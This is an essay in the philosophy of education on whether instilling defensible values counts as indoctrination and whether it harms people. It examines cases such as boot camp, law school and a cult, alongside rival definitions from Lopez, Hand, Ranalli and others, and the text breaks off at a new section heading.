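# Is Instilling Values Harmful When the Values Are Not False?

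## The question and the cases to be judged

Indoctrination is a way of shaping what people believe or care about, and most philosophers of education regard it as a corruption of teaching. Lopez (2013), in *The Nature of Indoctrination and Its Role in a Proper Education*, notes that writers once used the word almost interchangeably with "education" for formal learning of any kind, and that it only later became associated with coercion and manipulation. Hand (2025), in *Does indoctrination still matter?*, dates a broad consensus against indoctrination back at least half a century, and defends that consensus against recent sceptics who argue that indoctrination is impossible, unavoidable, or even desirable.

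The stock examples of harmful indoctrination are David Koresh's Branch Davidians (the Texas sect that ended in a siege and a fire in 1993), the Hitler Youth, and Winston Smith learning to love Big Brother in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. It is easy to see what is wrong in these cases, because the content is false, vicious or both. Boot camp, law school, a religious upbringing and moral education are harder to judge. Suppose training leaves someone firmly attached to a value that thoughtful people can defend, and the person is glad to have it and would not go back. Has anything bad happened to them?

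Their gladness is weaker evidence than it seems that the training did them good. A patient's gladness about a knee operation is decent evidence that it did her good, because the surgery doesn't change her standards for a good life. Training in values may change those standards, and if it does, the graduate's approval is partly a product of the training. As Lopez puts it, "No one minds being indoctrinated." A cult's recruits are as pleased with their condition as anybody. But an outsider's unease is no better as evidence, because outsiders have values of their own, and many are uneasy about soldiers, lawyers or nuns for reasons unrelated to how these people became what they are.

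APA Blog's *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk*, by the political philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel, describes how school disputes usually go: one side calls a book or topic indoctrination, the other side denies it, and whoever holds office decides. A teacher in Idaho was reprimanded for a classroom sign that read "Everyone is welcome here". In such disputes, calling something indoctrination mostly shows that the speaker dislikes the content. Judging whether training harmed or wronged someone requires more exact terms.

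### Values and beliefs

A value is something a person cares about in a way that guides deliberation. Lopez describes values as "habits of decision-making". Someone who considers both flavours and keeps choosing vanilla over chocolate values vanilla more. Reaching for the vanilla tub without thinking is a different sort of habit. Values also determine what a person accepts as a reason or as evidence. A woman who values her mother's advice treats "Mum thinks I should see a doctor" as a reason to see one, while her brother treats it as only an opinion. A trainer who changes what people accept as evidence therefore affects many of their later conclusions without arguing for any of them.

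Some values depend on others. Lopez imagines a kidnapper who holds a man's wife and will kill her if he comes to harm. The husband protects the kidnapper's life, though he would kill the kidnapper himself if he got the chance. He values the kidnapper's life only because he values his wife's. Lopez calls a value *freestanding* if a person holds it for its own sake. *Value indoctrination* then means intentionally causing a lasting change in someone's freestanding values, in order to shape how they deliberate and choose. This definition is close to Lopez's own. Rival definitions are based instead on beliefs, teaching methods or the teacher's aims.

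A belief is something a person takes to be true, and a person can hold one without being moved by it. In an example Lopez borrows, the devil knows better than anyone whether Jesus is the son of God, but he is not a Christian. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, argues that people can believe a thing valuable without valuing it, and can also value it without believing it valuable. He starts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's four conditions for valuing a thing for itself: believing it good, being prone to emotions about it, experiencing those emotions as fitting, and treating facts about it as reasons to act. People often meet only the first condition, as when someone judges the Icelandic sagas to be great literature but feels no pull towards them. Kubala's own example, of valuing without the belief, is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living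 in Munich during the 2008 European Cup, he starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players, and is disappointed when Germany lose the final. He doesn't find his disappointment silly, but he still says no when asked whether following football is worthwhile. Kubala rejects the reply that Rafael must have come to believe it worthwhile without noticing, because the only grounds for attributing that belief to him would be the feelings and conduct it was supposed to explain.

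Whether graduates of a course agree with its values is a separate question from whether those values motivate them. A law graduate may defend adversarial trials well in an essay without caring about them. A recruit may come home with a loyalty to his unit that he would not, on reflection, consider good.

### Required and optional values

A value is defensible if it is neither false nor destructive. A value is false when it rests on a false claim. For example, devotion to a man as the Messiah is false if he is not the Messiah. A value is destructive when living by it ruins the person who holds it or the people around them. Lopez gives the mild example of the conviction that one should smoke.

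Defensible values come in two kinds. *Optional* values are those that reasonable people may hold or lack. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that most of the things we pursue "are optional", and her examples include tastes in ice cream and music and the choice of a career or spouse. If one person prefers vanilla and another peanut-butter-cup, neither has made a mistake. Nagel thinks this is because such things get their value from our interest in them, whereas Kirwin thinks the value can already be in the things, and people's different histories and abilities equip them to appreciate different parts of it. "Optional" need only mean that a difference between two people's values does not by itself show that one of them is mistaken, which is true on either view.

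*Required* values are those that everyone has decisive reason to hold. A plausible candidate is counting another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. We treat someone who lacks that value differently from someone who dislikes opera. Metaethicists dispute whether any value is required, and a reader who doubts that any is can treat every defensible value as optional. For anyone who accepts the distinction, it matters because a person whom training has fixed on an optional value may have lost easy access to equally reasonable alternatives. This is less clearly true of a person fixed on a required value.

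### Harms and wrongs

A harm leaves someone worse off or in a bad condition, while a wrong violates a claim they have. The two often occur together, but Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, discusses Arthur Ripstein's example of a wrong without a harm. A stranger enters your house without damaging the lock, naps in your bed wearing hypoallergenic pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves everything clean. You lose nothing, but he has wronged you. Healey suggests that your interests in privacy and autonomy entitle you to expect strangers to stay out, and the napper violates that expectation whether or not he sets back any of your interests on that occasion. There can also be a harm without a wrong. A baker who opens a better shop may ruin the bakery across the street without violating any claim its owner has.

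Whether someone is "worse off" depends on what their condition is compared with. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, formally states one view, on which an event *e* is overall harmful for a person *S* if and only if *S* is better off in the closest possible world where *e* does not occur than *S* is as a result of *e*. On this view, boot camp harmed a recruit overall if he would have been better off had he never gone. Counterfactual accounts like this one dominate the field, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), though critics have raised many problem cases against them. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, prefers a comparison with how the person was before, and also considers the view that being badly off is itself a harm, without any comparison.

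Value training is difficult to assess under any of these accounts of harm. Comparative accounts require a measure of how well a life is going, and the soldier may use a different standard from the civilian he would otherwise have been. Accounts that make no comparison have a similar difficulty, since someone must still say which conditions are bad.

It helps to keep moral blame out of the notion of harm. In *Harm*, Rabenberg accepts as reasonable Ben Bradley's demand that a theory of harm should not presuppose that harming is wrong. Lopez uses the term more loosely. He counts an affront to autonomy as a harm, and so groups the complaint "they had no right to do this to me" with "this has made my life worse." If we separate the two complaints, we can recognize that a graduate may be thriving and still have a grievance, or that his life may have got worse although nobody violated any claim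 of his.

### Three families of objection

On a content-based account, indoctrination harms people because what it instils is false, unproven or destructive. On a reason-based account, it harms them because it damages, limits or bypasses their capacity to reason. On an autonomy-based account, it is objectionable because the indoctrinator usurps a person's authority over their own life and values.

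The families of accounts overlap, and philosophers disagree about how far each can succeed without the others. Lopez holds that reason-based accounts, like content-based ones, fail when the content is not false. Pavel suspects that people who claim to judge only how a value was taught are also judging the value itself without saying so, since closed-minded attachment to individual liberty would probably arouse less suspicion than closed-minded attachment to a religious doctrine. Both doubts are easier to assess by considering particular people.

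### Four cases

The *cult recruit* joins a sect like Koresh's and comes to treat its leader as the Messiah. This value shapes nearly every decision she makes, even the decision to hand over a daughter. It also shapes how she treats evidence, so when she is shown that the leader has made mistakes, she concludes that somebody is trying to trick her. Lopez describes this result closely but leaves the means mostly open, so a judge may imagine anything from patient persuasion to isolation and threats. The value is not defensible. The case serves as a control, because it would be hard to take seriously an account of what is bad about indoctrination if it implied that nothing was bad in this case.

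The *fire guard* is a recruit in basic training. His orders are to watch for fires and keep anyone whose name is not on a list out of the barracks. A captain in full dress uniform hammers on the door. The guard recognizes him, having seen him talking with the drill instructors, but the captain is not on the list. When the guard refuses to let him in, the captain shouts and threatens horrible punishments. Sometimes the guard holds out until an instructor comes up the stairs and lets the captain in. Far more often he reasons that the man is a captain and that there is no real danger, and he opens the door. The instructors then punish him severely, and the rest of his unit somewhat less.

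In Lopez's reading, the exercise teaches recruits to work out which order applies and to put that order above their own common sense, on the theory that common sense gets soldiers killed when they cannot see the whole situation. If it taught simple obedience to rank, opening the door would have been the right answer. The other value the training instils is loyalty to the unit over oneself. It instils these values by controlling the recruit's whole day (clothes, food, company), by intimidation, and through exercises like this one and dozens of smaller drills, such as folding T-shirts into eight-inch squares, though the shirts do not need to be folded that way. Officially, a graduate should still refuse an unlawful order.

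The *law student* arrives thinking that one should deal reasonably with people and follow one's conscience. She learns that a lawyer's duty as a "zealous advocate" outranks her personal scruples. If opposing counsel asks for "documents" and forgets to define the word, she may leave out a highly relevant photograph, though she knows perfectly well that he would want it. She may have to undermine a witness whom she strongly suspects of telling the truth. Her professors teach this through questioning in front of the class, grading on a fixed curve, and stories in which the careless lawyer who forgot the definition is the villain. They do sometimes offer reasons, for instance that clients must be able to speak freely. Lopez's complaint is that these are reasons for having zealous advocates in general, and never reasons why this particular student should give up her own view of right and wrong.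 Others who object meet gentle mockery. He recalls a professor who asked a class of about 150 how many agreed with a student's moral objection, and one other hand went up. (He thinks that the professor was honestly curious.)

Lopez draws both professional cases from personal experience, having spent a short time with the United States Air Force and practised law for six years. The cases are good evidence of what such training can be like but weak evidence of how often it is like that. He admits that law school is much less effective than military training, and that some professors teach "thinking like a lawyer" purely as a technical skill. The values are optional in that nobody has to become a soldier or a lawyer, but anyone who does has reason to hold the values that go with the work.

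In the *correct principle*, the simplest case, somebody trains a person never to question a moral principle that happens to be true. Lopez's example is the categorical imperative, Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. If the rule is true, valuing it is as good a candidate for a required value as any. Lopez stipulates that it is true and doesn't say who does the training or how. One might picture a school that teaches pupils to ask "what if everyone did that?" about everything they plan, and to regard any doubt about the question as a temptation. Stipulating that the rule is true separates how a person holds a value from whether the value is a good one. People judging real cases can't stipulate this, and those who train others in falsehoods are generally just as sure that they are teaching the truth.

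### The order of the questions

Each case can make a judge uneasy for several reasons at once, and a judge who takes the questions one at a time is less likely to mistake one kind of unease for another.

1. Was the training indoctrination? Much instruction changes what people know or can do and leaves alone what they care about. A convinced pacifist could learn to clean a rifle.
2. Is the content bad? False or destructive content can account for a harm by itself. If the value is defensible, it matters next whether it is required or optional.
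3. Did the training damage the person's reasoning? One thing to look for is closed-mindedness, an unwillingness or inability to take seriously reasons against what one holds. Argument alone will not settle this; it takes evidence about what happens to people who go through such training.
4. Did it violate their autonomy? Here the judge asks what the person knew beforehand, what they agreed to and whether they could leave. A violation may be a wrong even if the person is flourishing.
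5. How do the new values stand to the old ones? A woman who has wanted to be a soldier since childhood and a reluctant conscript can take the same course and come out with the same values.
6. How does all this differ from ordinary value formation, in which people come to hold values through upbringing, friendship, work, example and experience? Nobody chooses their parents, and few people reason their way to their friends. An objection that has survived the other five questions may turn out to condemn these as well, and the judge then has to decide whether to accept that or to give up the objection.

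## Deciding whether the training was indoctrination

Philosophers of education have defined indoctrination by what is taught, how it is taught, what the teacher intends, or how it affects the pupil. To judge whether boot camp or law school indoctrinates, we need to know whether a given definition allows for indoctrination into something true or defensible. If it doesn't, then training soldiers or lawyers in defensible values can't count as indoctrination, whatever the training involves.

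### Content

Antony Flew defined indoctrination as instilling beliefs "that are either false or not known to be true". He added that the beliefs must be doctrinal, meaning part of some ideology, so teaching a child that smoking is bad would not normally count. John Wilson made evidence the test instead. In his view, a teacher indoctrinates by teaching something uncertain as if it were certain. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, quotes his explanation that a belief is certain only if "any sane and sensible person", given the relevant facts and arguments, would necessarily hold it. By this standard the multiplication table is certain but political, religious and moral beliefs are not, and Wilson doubted that we even know what kind of evidence would make them certain.

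R. M. Hare questioned what "sane and sensible" means. If we disqualify only a few people as not sane and sensible, then for almost any moral belief, someone who still qualifies will dispute it. A mother who tells her son flatly that cruelty is wrong would then be indoctrinating him. Wilson could answer that she should teach it as probable and give opposing beliefs equal consideration, but that seems a strange way to raise a four-year-old.

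Both formulas allow for indoctrination into truths, but only truths that nobody knows or that sensible people dispute. I. A. Snook, who edited the collection in which much of this debate appeared, thought it must also be possible to indoctrinate people into what is certain, and Lopez agrees. A teacher might have the correct politics and ample evidence for them, yet teach so that the evidence plays no part and her pupils become zealots, even though their beliefs are true.

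A stricter content criterion excludes such pupils because it counts teaching as indoctrination only when the ideology taught is false or unjustified. Ranalli, in *Indoctrination*, explains that a defender of the theory may adopt this criterion because, if teaching any ideology is indoctrination, then so is teaching children why democracy is just. Ranalli objects that reasonable people disagree about which ideologies are false or unjustified. A worse problem is that the criterion settles by definition whether instilling defensible values can be indoctrination. Pupils trained never to question Kant's categorical imperative are indoctrinated if Kant was wrong but not if he was right, even though their lessons and state of mind are the same in both cases.

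Falsehood isn't enough for indoctrination either. Lopez imagines a medieval naturalist who believes, on the evidence available to him, that the earth is the centre of the universe and teaches this to his students as fact. He knows that the dominant theology depends on this claim but is indifferent to theology, and he hopes his students will pick up his attitude to scientific inquiry. What he teaches is false and ideologically charged, so Flew's formula implies that he is indoctrinating them, though he seems merely to be mistaken. Wilson's version avoids this result because the naturalist had publicly acceptable evidence, but only by making the verdict depend on what people knew at the time.

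### Wrongness in the definition

A definition can also settle the matter in advance by making wrongness part of what indoctrination means. Snook left "teaching young children correct behavior" and "teaching facts by rote" out of his analysis, reasoning that because they are unavoidable, they could not be immoral as indoctrination is. Rauno Huttunen, in *Indoctrination and the Un-growth of Morality* (2016), defines indoctrination as "unethical influencing" and grants that this makes it easy to reject. Taylor (2014), in *Education and the open mind*, calls it "a type of bad teaching". If indoctrination is wrong by definition, we can't ask whether indoctrinating someone in a defensible value is ever permissible. Two people who agree on every fact about boot camp but disagree about whether it is justified will then disagree about whether to call it indoctrination.

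Lopez thinks this gets things backwards. If indoctrination is bad, it should be bad because of what it is. Progressive educators often condemn rote learning, for instance, but it would be better to find out whether rote learning is indoctrination before judging it.

A neutral definition also weakens an objection that Pavel raises on the APA Blog. She argues that any definition of indoctrination will include too much, because children acquire their capacity to reason partly through processes that are not rational, such as learning a language, growing up with a family's habits and becoming attached to things. She asks what it would mean for second graders to be appropriately open-minded about the flag on their classroom wall. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses "indoctrination" to condemn, but it matters less if the word only describes, since a teacher can then admit that the flag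 indoctrinates a little and ask whether that is objectionable. Pavel would reply that we might as well drop the word and argue about what schools should teach. But a judge must consider a particular trainee, and two people can acquire the same good value in ways that give only one of them a grievance.

The definitions are unlikely to help much in practice, however. In *The DDI, ESK, and ME*, Lang (2009) reviewed a century of argument about indoctrination, for which the dominant definition is teaching that stunts rationality. Lang found no recorded case in which this definition had led anyone to identify specific indoctrinators or had moved them to teach differently.

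### Method

Some earlier writers in the debate thought of indoctrination as a set of techniques, such as propaganda, censorship and reliance on authority. Wilson pointed out that good teachers use similar techniques to teach the multiplication table and French grammar. Brian Crittenden's more careful account starts with content. He defines indoctrination in a broad sense as teaching beliefs that form part of a "world view or comprehensive 'philosophy' of life". The "mis-educative" kind occurs when the presentation "violates the criteria of inquiry", or when the teacher uses methods that conflict with the nature of inquiry or with moral principles. Someone can teach a true world view in this way, for example by hiding the objections to it.

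Lopez finds the account circular. If running a harmless electric current through pupils' heads reliably gave them a perfect, reflective understanding of a subject, we would soon count it as a respectable teaching method. So a method is respectable because of the condition it leaves people in, and we need some idea of what an indoctrinated person is like before we can say which methods indoctrinate.

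This is a good objection to defining indoctrination by its methods, but methods remain useful as evidence. A judge can find out what the instructors did far more easily than what went on in the recruit's head. But giving reasons in class is an unreliable sign that instructors aren't indoctrinating. Ranalli notes that teachers can indoctrinate students in the belief that God exists while supplying arguments for it and rebuttals to the usual challenges. The students can then engage with some criticisms, and an observer may take them for independent thinkers. So law professors could be indoctrinating their students even though they offer reasons for zealous advocacy.

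### Intention

Snook says people indoctrinate when they teach anything "with the intention that it be believed regardless of the evidence." His definition is more useful here than Flew's because it covers the teaching of true beliefs. Thomas Green's definition is similar. He says the teacher intends the pupil to hold the belief independently of any later inquiry, and so "secure against the threat of change". J. P. White wrote in 1967 that the indoctrinator tries to induce belief "in such a way that nothing will shake that belief". *Moral education and indoctrination* (Hand, 2018) reports that by 2016 White had changed this to "trying to prevent reflection on a belief".

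Hare and William Heard Kilpatrick considered the teacher's ultimate purpose. Hare held that indoctrination begins only when adults try to stop children from becoming more able to think for themselves, and Kilpatrick that the indoctrinator wants the pupil to think as the indoctrinator chooses. On Hare's view, a father who tells his three-year-old that hitting is wrong, with no discussion, isn't indoctrinating her if he hopes she will think the matter through when she is older. A drill instructor might likewise say that unthinking obedience is only a stage and that soldiers learn judgement later. This is a reasonable defence if somebody has planned the later stage. Lopez points out that, awkwardly, there has still been no indoctrination if the teaching breaks off halfway and leaves the pupil inflexible. Any fault would lie in leaving the pupil in that state.

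Intention accounts for the naturalist nicely, since he has no wish to turn out zealots. It does less well with teachers who produce zealots without wishing to. Beddor (2023) offers Mark, a fervent Marxist who teaches a class in political philosophy, as someone who might indoctrinate his students unwittingly. Casement constructs three cases of the same kind:

- A teacher plays devil's advocate and argues that anyone who kills should be killed in return. He wants his students to attack the view, but some of them accept it on his authority.
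- A teacher sets out three positions on stealing and wants the students to choose for themselves. His own view shows through, and the students who are in awe of him adopt it.
- A teacher leads a discussion of the morality of slavery in a lesson on the American Civil War. His students come away believing that southern whites are bigots, which he never meant to convey.

Casement considers all three to be indoctrination. He agrees that indoctrination requires a teacher who intends to affect a learner, but the teacher may intend only to educate. The case about stealing is the most persuasive, because the students take their view from the teacher's authority even though he has asked them to think. The Civil War case is weak, since we don't know how the students hold their new belief. They may have drawn a hasty conclusion that they would give up after ten minutes' discussion.

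Attempts to instill a value can also fail. Casement mentions a teacher who tries to indoctrinate his students with the belief that premarital sex is sinful and finds that many of them reject it. Whether or not we call his efforts indoctrination, those students have not acquired the value. This matters for institutions with grand statements of purpose, because a military academy may say that it forms character but have little effect on its students.

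### Outcome

Harvey Siegel defines indoctrination by its result, a "non-evidential" style of belief, whatever aims, methods and content produced it. In a passage that Lang quotes, Siegel distinguishes this style from merely lacking grounds. A child may be unable to justify a belief and still be ready to take reasons into account when she meets them, whereas a person who believes non-evidentially is not moved by reasons for or against. This distinction applies whether or not the belief is true.

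In 2017 Rebecca Taylor proposed closed-mindedness as the characteristic outcome of indoctrination. Battaly (2018) defines closed-mindedness as being unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options, and treats dogmatism as the special case of being unwilling to consider alternatives to a belief one already holds. Because being unable is enough, people can become closed-minded through bad luck in their surroundings, without being to blame.

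White replied to Taylor in the same year. According to Carreon (2023), in *A method-based corruptionist account of indoctrination*, White defined indoctrination by intention rather than outcome, focused on the prevention of reflection where Taylor had focused on closed-mindedness, and argued that policy is the main driver of indoctrination. Carreon presents Taylor as requiring a relation between one teacher and one pupil, but Taylor had objected to accounts that look only at that pair, and wanted to include everyone whose authority in the system helps to produce closed minds. She and White therefore seem closer than Carreon's summary suggests. Both could call it indoctrination when a ministry removes every objection from a syllabus and leaves honest teachers to deliver it. They would still disagree about a ministry that had the same effect through carelessness.

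Hand sides with the outcome theorists, and replies to White that teaching that prevents people from thinking for themselves is as plainly bad as teaching that aims to. He also connects outcome with content. He argues that when the evidence for a belief can plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, a teacher can't demonstrate that the belief is true, so the teacher can only convince pupils through manipulation or psychological pressure, and beliefs acquired that way are hard to shift. But Hand thinks a sound argument supports the basic prohibitions on killing, stealing and lying, and that parents may therefore cultivate them without indoctrinating. If he is right, people may teach some required values as true, but not a contested ideal of the good life. However, Hand moves too quickly from the lack of a demonstration to manipulation. Pupils believe many things simply because a teacher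 told them, and a teacher's word is usually decent evidence.

White gives the example of a teacher and a boy who live alone on an island with no astronomical data. The boy trusts the teacher utterly, and the teacher gets him to believe that Uranus has seven moons, to show that it can be done. White thought that this was indoctrination and concluded that indoctrination needs no doctrine. Lopez thinks that the teacher has only told a lie in a place where nobody could expose it. The boy's belief has not been challenged, and he might give it up if it were. Suppose that a boat brings an astronomy book. If the boy reads it and changes his mind, he was only misinformed. If he decides that the book must be a forgery because his teacher knows best, something has gone wrong with him, but the fault lies in his trust in the teacher, which he had before the lesson about Uranus. Lopez adds that teaching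 a fact with no bearing on anything the boy will ever decide only resembles indoctrination.

Lopez also objects to outcome theories in general. If a falling stone struck someone on the head and left them believing something uncritically, we might at first suppose they had been indoctrinated, but we would withdraw the word on learning about the stone. This doesn't refute Siegel, whose formula concerns the results of "belief inculcation", because being hit by a stone isn't inculcation. Nor does it affect Casement, who requires a teacher. Outcome theorists must also accept that the naturalist may indoctrinate one student and not another with the same lecture. Lopez counts this against them, but the same lecture can also educate one student and leave another as ignorant as before.

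On outcome theories, people can be indoctrinated into truths. In Ranalli's example, pupils learn that the earth is round, never hear what flat-earthers say, and hold the belief dogmatically. Ranalli's own account, in *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* (2022), traces the closed-mindedness to "epistemically insulating content", content that includes a warning that taking the alternatives seriously is wicked or irrational. A school that treats doubts about Kant's principle as temptations is teaching such content, even if the principle is sound.

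Even so, applying Battaly's definition requires judgements about content, because it depends on which alternatives are "relevant". Ranalli notes that philosophers disagree about whether an alternative is relevant when it is likely to be true or when the believer has good reason to think it is. This causes little trouble for optional values, since reasonable people live by the alternatives and a person who can't take them seriously is missing something. It is much less clear which alternatives to a required value, if any, deserve serious consideration.

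### From beliefs to values

Nearly everyone in this debate writes about beliefs. Snook said outright that indoctrination concerns statements that can be true or false, and Lang regards this view as typical of the literature. The view fits a creed but fits boot camp less well, because loyalty to one's unit is not a statement, and it is hard to say what being loyal "regardless of the evidence" would mean.

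Lopez begins with an ambiguity in that phrase. A person might admit that the evidence against her belief is good and go on believing anyway, which is rare and close to madness. More often, she has changed her mind about what counts as evidence. Suppose someone in Orwell's novel trusts Big Brother above everything. Big Brother says that two and two make five, while Emmanuel Goldstein, the Party's great enemy, says that they make four. She concludes that Goldstein is not to be trusted. Her conclusion follows reasonably well from her trust in Big Brother, and she will be able to dismiss the next piece of contrary evidence just as easily. She also differs from a brainwashed person, who acts on command without deliberating.

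This is why Lopez defines indoctrination by a change in freestanding values, whether the indoctrinator adds a new value or alters the weight of an old one. On this definition, resistance to evidence is a common symptom of indoctrination, and ideology is common but not required. For example, someone could indoctrinate a person with an absolute devotion to the American rule against wearing white after Labor Day, though the case would be too trivial to worry anyone.

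Lopez's definition is the best suited to defensible values, because it doesn't mention truth and so applies to loyalty or a love of opera as readily as to a creed. Raimondi (2021) similarly argues in *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination* that indoctrination instils a pattern of responding to reasons that systematically leads people to choose what the manipulator wants. But Raimondi calls the pattern defective, which leaves it unclear whether someone whose pattern keeps leading her to the right answer has been indoctrinated. On Lopez's definition, the change in her values is enough to count as indoctrination.

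The obvious objection is that the definition includes too much, and Lopez tests it on the geometry lesson in Plato's *Meno*. Socrates asks a slave boy how to double the size of a square. The boy first proposes doubling the sides, but sees that this makes the square four times as large. He then tries sides one and a half times as long, which still makes it too large. After more questions, he sees that the side of the new square must be the diagonal of the old one. From then on he will reason differently about squares, and if his master tells him that doubling the sides doubles the square, he may trust a diagram over his master. Socrates brought all this about deliberately, but a definition that counts his lesson as indoctrination would be useless.

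Lopez replies, first, that the boy already wanted right answers and trusted his eyes and his arithmetic. Socrates showed him how to find those answers, so any new respect for diagrams depends on those older values. Second, Lopez replies that Socrates didn't intend to change what the boy cared about. If the boy became a fanatic about squares, that would be an accident, though Socrates might be to blame for not foreseeing it.

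The replies keep this lesson from counting as indoctrination, but the definition is still broad. Lopez accepts that if Socrates had set out to make an indifferent boy care about mathematical truth, and had succeeded, it would have been indoctrination. By the same reasoning, a teacher indoctrinates her pupils if she sets out to make them love poetry and succeeds by reading it to them well. Pavel writes that she went on with philosophy less because of any argument for the examined life than because Socrates impressed her. If her professor was hoping for that, the professor indoctrinated her. Most people would find this an odd thing to say, and it is acceptable only if "indoctrination" doesn't imply criticism. The reply about Socrates' intentions also brings back the problem of Mark the Marxist, who may permanently change his students' values without ever having meant to.

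### What a judge should record

None of these definitions is enough to decide a hard case on its own, but each points to something a judge should write down.

The first step is to identify what changed in the recruit, and "he became a soldier" is too vague. He learned some skills, came to believe some facts, and may have begun to care about something for its own sake. Early in basic training, when he is on fire guard, he probably keeps the door shut because he fears punishment. That is coercion, and it lasts only as long as the threat does. If he still puts written orders above his own common sense years later, when he manages a warehouse and no longer fears punishment, he has acquired a freestanding value.

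The judge should then ask who, if anyone, intended the change. Suppose one law professor wants her students to become zealous advocates, while another teaches the same cases purely as a technical skill. A student may leave either class with the same values, but on Lopez's definition only the first professor has indoctrinated her. The judge should also consider the people who designed the course, since they may have had purposes that the instructors don't share. If anyone claims that unquestioning acceptance was only a stage, the record should include whatever they did to end that stage.

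The useful details about the trainers' methods are what they rewarded and punished, what they hid, and what happened to people who objected. If the trainers gave reasons, the judge should note whether these supported the change in this trainee or only the existence of the profession. The judge should also record any suggestion that doubt is shameful, whether or not the value is sound.

How firmly the person holds the value is the hardest thing to establish. Confidence is poor evidence, because people can be confident and still listen. It is better to find out whether the graduate thought about a serious objection from someone she respected or tried to explain why that person couldn't be trusted. But she may never have faced such an objection. A lawyer who has spent thirty years among people who share her idea of a lawyer's duty is rather like the boy on the island before the boat comes, because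 nobody, including her, knows how she would respond to one.

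## Judging the content of the values

The cult recruit's devotion to her leader is false because he isn't the Messiah, and philosophers can agree on that whatever they think about ethics. The soldier's loyalty is harder to assess. He can have his facts right about the others in his unit and still put them before himself. If his loyalty is false, the false claim must be something like "it is good to put the unit first", and philosophers disagree about what kind of claim that is.

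### What a false value would be

Moral realists think that some things are good or worth caring about regardless of what anyone believes. For a realist, a person's value is false if they treat something as good when it isn't. A whole army could share such a value without anyone noticing that it is false.

Expressivists think that someone who calls loyalty good is expressing approval, not describing anything. On this view, no value is true or false in the realist's sense. Many expressivists still call values true or false, but when they call a recruit's value false, they are expressing their own rejection of it. They can give reasons for rejecting it, such as what it leads people to do, but they can't claim to have checked it against the moral facts.

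Relativists think that a value is true or false only by the standards of some group. This makes value training especially awkward to judge, because the training moves people from one group to another. When the army trains a recruit from a Quaker family, he gains a false value by his family's standards and loses a false value by the army's. A relativist has to choose which group's standards to use, and neither choice looks right for every case. If we always used the new group's standards, any training that made people full members of a group would make their new values true. Always using the old group's standards would mean that nobody could be trained out of a bad upbringing into something better.

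Someone judging a value can get quite far without settling this dispute. She can find out whether the value depends on a factual claim and how living by it affects people. She needs to say which of the three views she holds only if both answers are favourable and she still wants to call the value false.

### Whether soldiers and lawyers learn anything false

Lopez thinks that neither boot camp nor law school trains people in false values. If you want to be a soldier, he says, it is true that you ought to follow orders, and if you want to be a lawyer, it is true that you should accept zealous advocacy. Both statements are plausible, but we can make similar statements about almost any role. If you want to be a good Mafia enforcer, you ought to break the legs of people who don't pay. If you want to be a good Branch Davidian, you ought to obey Koresh. We learn from these conditionals what a role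 demands, but not whether anybody should take it on.

They also fit badly with Lopez's own account, on which indoctrination produces freestanding values. The conditional supports only a derivative value, that of following orders because you want to be a soldier and for as long as you do. The former recruit who now manages a warehouse still ranks written orders above his common sense, even though he no longer wants to be a soldier and the conditional therefore gives him no reason to.

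A better defence would appeal to the recruit's own commitments. Hand (2019) points out in *In defence of rational moral education* that commitments create reasons. Someone who enters a monogamous relationship acquires reasons to be faithful that she didn't have before, and they are meant to override passing desires. A recruit who takes an oath may similarly acquire reasons to obey, even when he would rather not be a soldier. But Hand also says that we can ask beforehand whether the reasons for making a commitment are good, and that they can't be if they presuppose the commitment. The recruit's oath therefore doesn't show that he had good reasons to take it, any more than a Mafia enforcer's oath does.

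Lopez does argue that the roles of soldier and lawyer are worth having. He says that a civilization needs soldiers to survive, and that skilled but individualistic warriors, such as the Scottish Highlanders, have tended to lose to armies that train people to think like soldiers. Lawyers keep the courts running, and without courts people would take justice into their own hands. In an adversarial court, an unyielding lawyer serves a client best. Since the survival of society is worth pursuing, Lopez finds it extremely hard to imagine that the values these professions need are simply bad.

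This is a more serious argument, but discipline helps an army to win whatever it is fighting for, so the value of discipline depends partly on the cause. Lopez has in mind the forces of modern Western democracies, which strengthens his argument, though democracies can fight unjust wars. His argument about lawyers depends on the legal system, because some systems leave much more of the inquiry to the judge and rely less on partisan advocates. A society's need for some soldiers and some lawyers also doesn't give any particular person a reason to become one. Lopez makes the same complaint about the reasons law professors give for zealous advocacy.

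Lopez claims only that the values are not false or harmful while people keep them "in their limited place", and he admits that lawyers often carry their combativeness into their personal lives. He adds that anyone who objects to these values can imagine a similar course that instils better ones by the same methods. This is enough to show that indoctrination need not be harmful, which is his purpose, but it doesn't help someone who has to judge an actual graduate. The best case for calling a soldier's or lawyer's values defensible is that the institution does something worthwhile and that the values don't take over the rest of the person's life, so anyone judging a graduate has to check both.

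### The harm of acting on bad values

If the content of the values really is bad, the cult recruit relies on her mistake in almost everything she decides, whereas someone who wrongly believes that Melbourne is the capital of Australia may only lose a quiz. The recruit's reasoning may be perfectly good, but as Lopez says, her decisions will be much less justified than they seem to her.

A content-based account can also explain why a contented cult member is badly off without relying on an outsider's idea of a good life. She wants to serve the Messiah but is serving David Koresh, so she is failing by her own standard, whether or not she ever finds out. This explanation avoids some of the difficulty of comparing her life with the one she would have led under different values. But it works only where the value depends on a factual mistake. For destructive values, we need at least a rough idea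 of what damages a life, such as illness or the loss of one's children. An expressivist can accept this part about destructive values, because smoking gives people cancer whether or not "one ought to smoke" can be false.

Bertrand Russell's objection to dogmatic teaching strengthens the account. According to Lopez, Russell championed critical thinking because he feared that people taught dogmatically would be unable to abandon their beliefs if these proved mistaken. Lopez thinks that this objection, which seems to be about damage to reasoning, is at bottom a worry about being stuck with a false belief. Dogmatism would hold little danger for someone who was taught by God and so learned only truths, and it might even do her good.

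Lopez is probably right about what motivates the argument, but Russell's worry also applies to people whose beliefs happen to be true. Human trainers make mistakes, as defenders of reason-based accounts also point out, and a trainer who makes a value hard to give up is taking a risk with someone else's life. A patient would have a complaint against a surgeon who operated drunk, even if the operation left the patient no worse off. Similarly, the risk may have wronged a trainee even if the value turns out to be sound and has done no harm.

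### The objection that this is only the harm of being lied to

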